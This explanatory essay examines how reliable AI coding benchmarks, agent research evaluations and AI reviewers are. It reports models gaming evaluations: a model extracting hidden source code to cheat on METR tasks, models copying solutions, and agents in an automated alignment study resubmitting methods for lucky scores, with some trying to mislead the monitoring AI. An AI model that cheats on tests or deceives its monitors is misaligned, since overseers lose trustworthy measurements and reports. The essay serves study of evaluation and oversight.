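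In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, and flaws in the benchmark may have caused many of those failures.

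Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training, because these were public, and this raised their scores. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, all three could reproduce details of the original fixes or descriptions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Since faulty tests lowered the scores, the two errors could offset each other and make the total look reasonable even though neither was small.

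OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After closer checks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole benchmark was broken. If that is right, a model that scored 80.3% passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some tests were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from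 the projects' records.

The audits show that a few points' difference between two models on these benchmarks meant little, and that a careful check by experts in 2024 had missed many faults. Neither audit shows that coding ability had stopped improving.

### How METR scored a model that cheated

Cheating can change a measurement much more than faulty tests do. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

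| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but that may understate what the model could do if it followed the rules. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval becomes so wide. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

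METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion did not depend on which row of the table was chosen. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review.

### Agents that could build but not judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that no program can score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional money for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The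 agents could not find the answers online because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders liked the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

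The two agents went wrong in deciding what to test and when to start again. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals for detecting unusual data, failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". When AI reviewers gave their drafts mostly poor reviews, both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. They finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

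Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some leading members of the team also disclose that they had argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software and saw similar failures. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, so the result may not hold for long.

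### Agents with a score to improve

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better on a different kind of problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and making things up. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

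Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting one weak benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

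For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved behaviour in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations. When agents worked from only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, which is good evidence that variety in the tests matters.

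The comparison with people is weaker. Chen's team collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal training for this purpose. That figure overstates the agent's advantage, because the agent was improving its score on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic's training also has to deal with problems outside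 the ten.

Chen's agents succeeded where Kirgis's failed partly because their work was scored often, which removed much of the need for the judgment that Kirgis's agents lacked. An agent that can see within an hour that its idea has failed doesn't need good instincts about when to give up. Chen's agents also worked in teams, shared their results and had to meet a lower standard than that of a NeurIPS paper.

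### What makes a result easy to score

Wen and colleagues call such problems "outcome-gradable". Researchers can write down the measure before the work starts, a program can calculate it, and the result arrives soon enough to guide the next attempt. Weather forecasting has the same advantage because forecasters can compare their predictions with the actual weather every day. It is harder to score how well researchers choose an important question, decide whether an experiment tests it and judge when to abandon an approach, because people may disagree even after seeing the results.

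Some failures are easy to recognise but slow to appear. If each test takes half an hour, five GPUs can test 150 methods in 15 hours. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, the same 150 tests would take 90 days. More GPUs would allow more tests at once, but a researcher who uses each round's results to plan the next would still need three days per round.

Testing for rare failures also takes many observations. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without seeing it. If each run lasts three days, that is 9,000 days of running time. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect that safety research may improve more slowly than the models' abilities. They also note that agents have no score to improve if a failure is so new that nobody has written a benchmark for it.

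### What happened to code review

Software companies already have far more AI-written work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study used records from 802 developers to count pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review.

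By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. After comparing each developer before and after adopting AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimated that adoption was linked to about 1.46 times as many pull requests per developer. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

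| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With written comments from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but they increasingly approved them without comment. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to soon submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it cannot rule out slower damage, because the records did not cover service failures or how hard the code would be to maintain. The company also sells business software, and a faulty research result may be harder to notice than a faulty program that customers use every day.

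### Whether AI reviewers can take over

Some researchers think AI will solve the checking problem it has created. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects AI systems eventually to write and review papers, because they produce text faster than people can read it. Human review is also a low standard to beat. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

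AI reviewers already find real problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers made, 81.8% were correct. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials at two computer science conferences, where 92.1% of participants found the AI feedback helpful. Among authors of theory papers, 35.4% found gaps that took over an hour to fix. OpenAI's investigation of SWE-Bench Pro also depended on agents that could run the code and study failed attempts, work that would once have taken people too long.

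But adding AI reviewers may not add much independent judgment. In the *Nature* study, pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. If three reviewers each miss 30% of serious errors, together they will miss only 2.7% if they err independently, but still 30% if they all miss the same errors. Real AI reviewers fall somewhere in between.

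A harsh review also doesn't prove that the reviewer can recognise good work. The agents' own reviewer in Kirgis's main experiments never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so a program that rejected everything would have done as well. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. To measure a reviewer's judgment, researchers would have to test the reviewer on good and bad papers whose quality they had established independently.

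AI researchers may also learn to get past AI reviewers. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the AI that approved their plans. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. However, the 39 include only the cases that the monitor caught, and Chen's team warns that agents trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

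Unintended errors may be even harder to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could produce a convincing case that a model is safe, but with mistakes that both people and AI systems miss. Their argument is about work that is hard to supervise, so Chen's success with measurable faults does not refute it.

AI reviewers will probably remove much of the delay in checking code, calculations and routine experiments, especially if they can rerun the work instead of only reading about it. They are less likely to shorten checks that require watching a system in use for months. A reviewer can suggest that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, but somebody still has to compare the benchmark's scores with what happens when people use the model.
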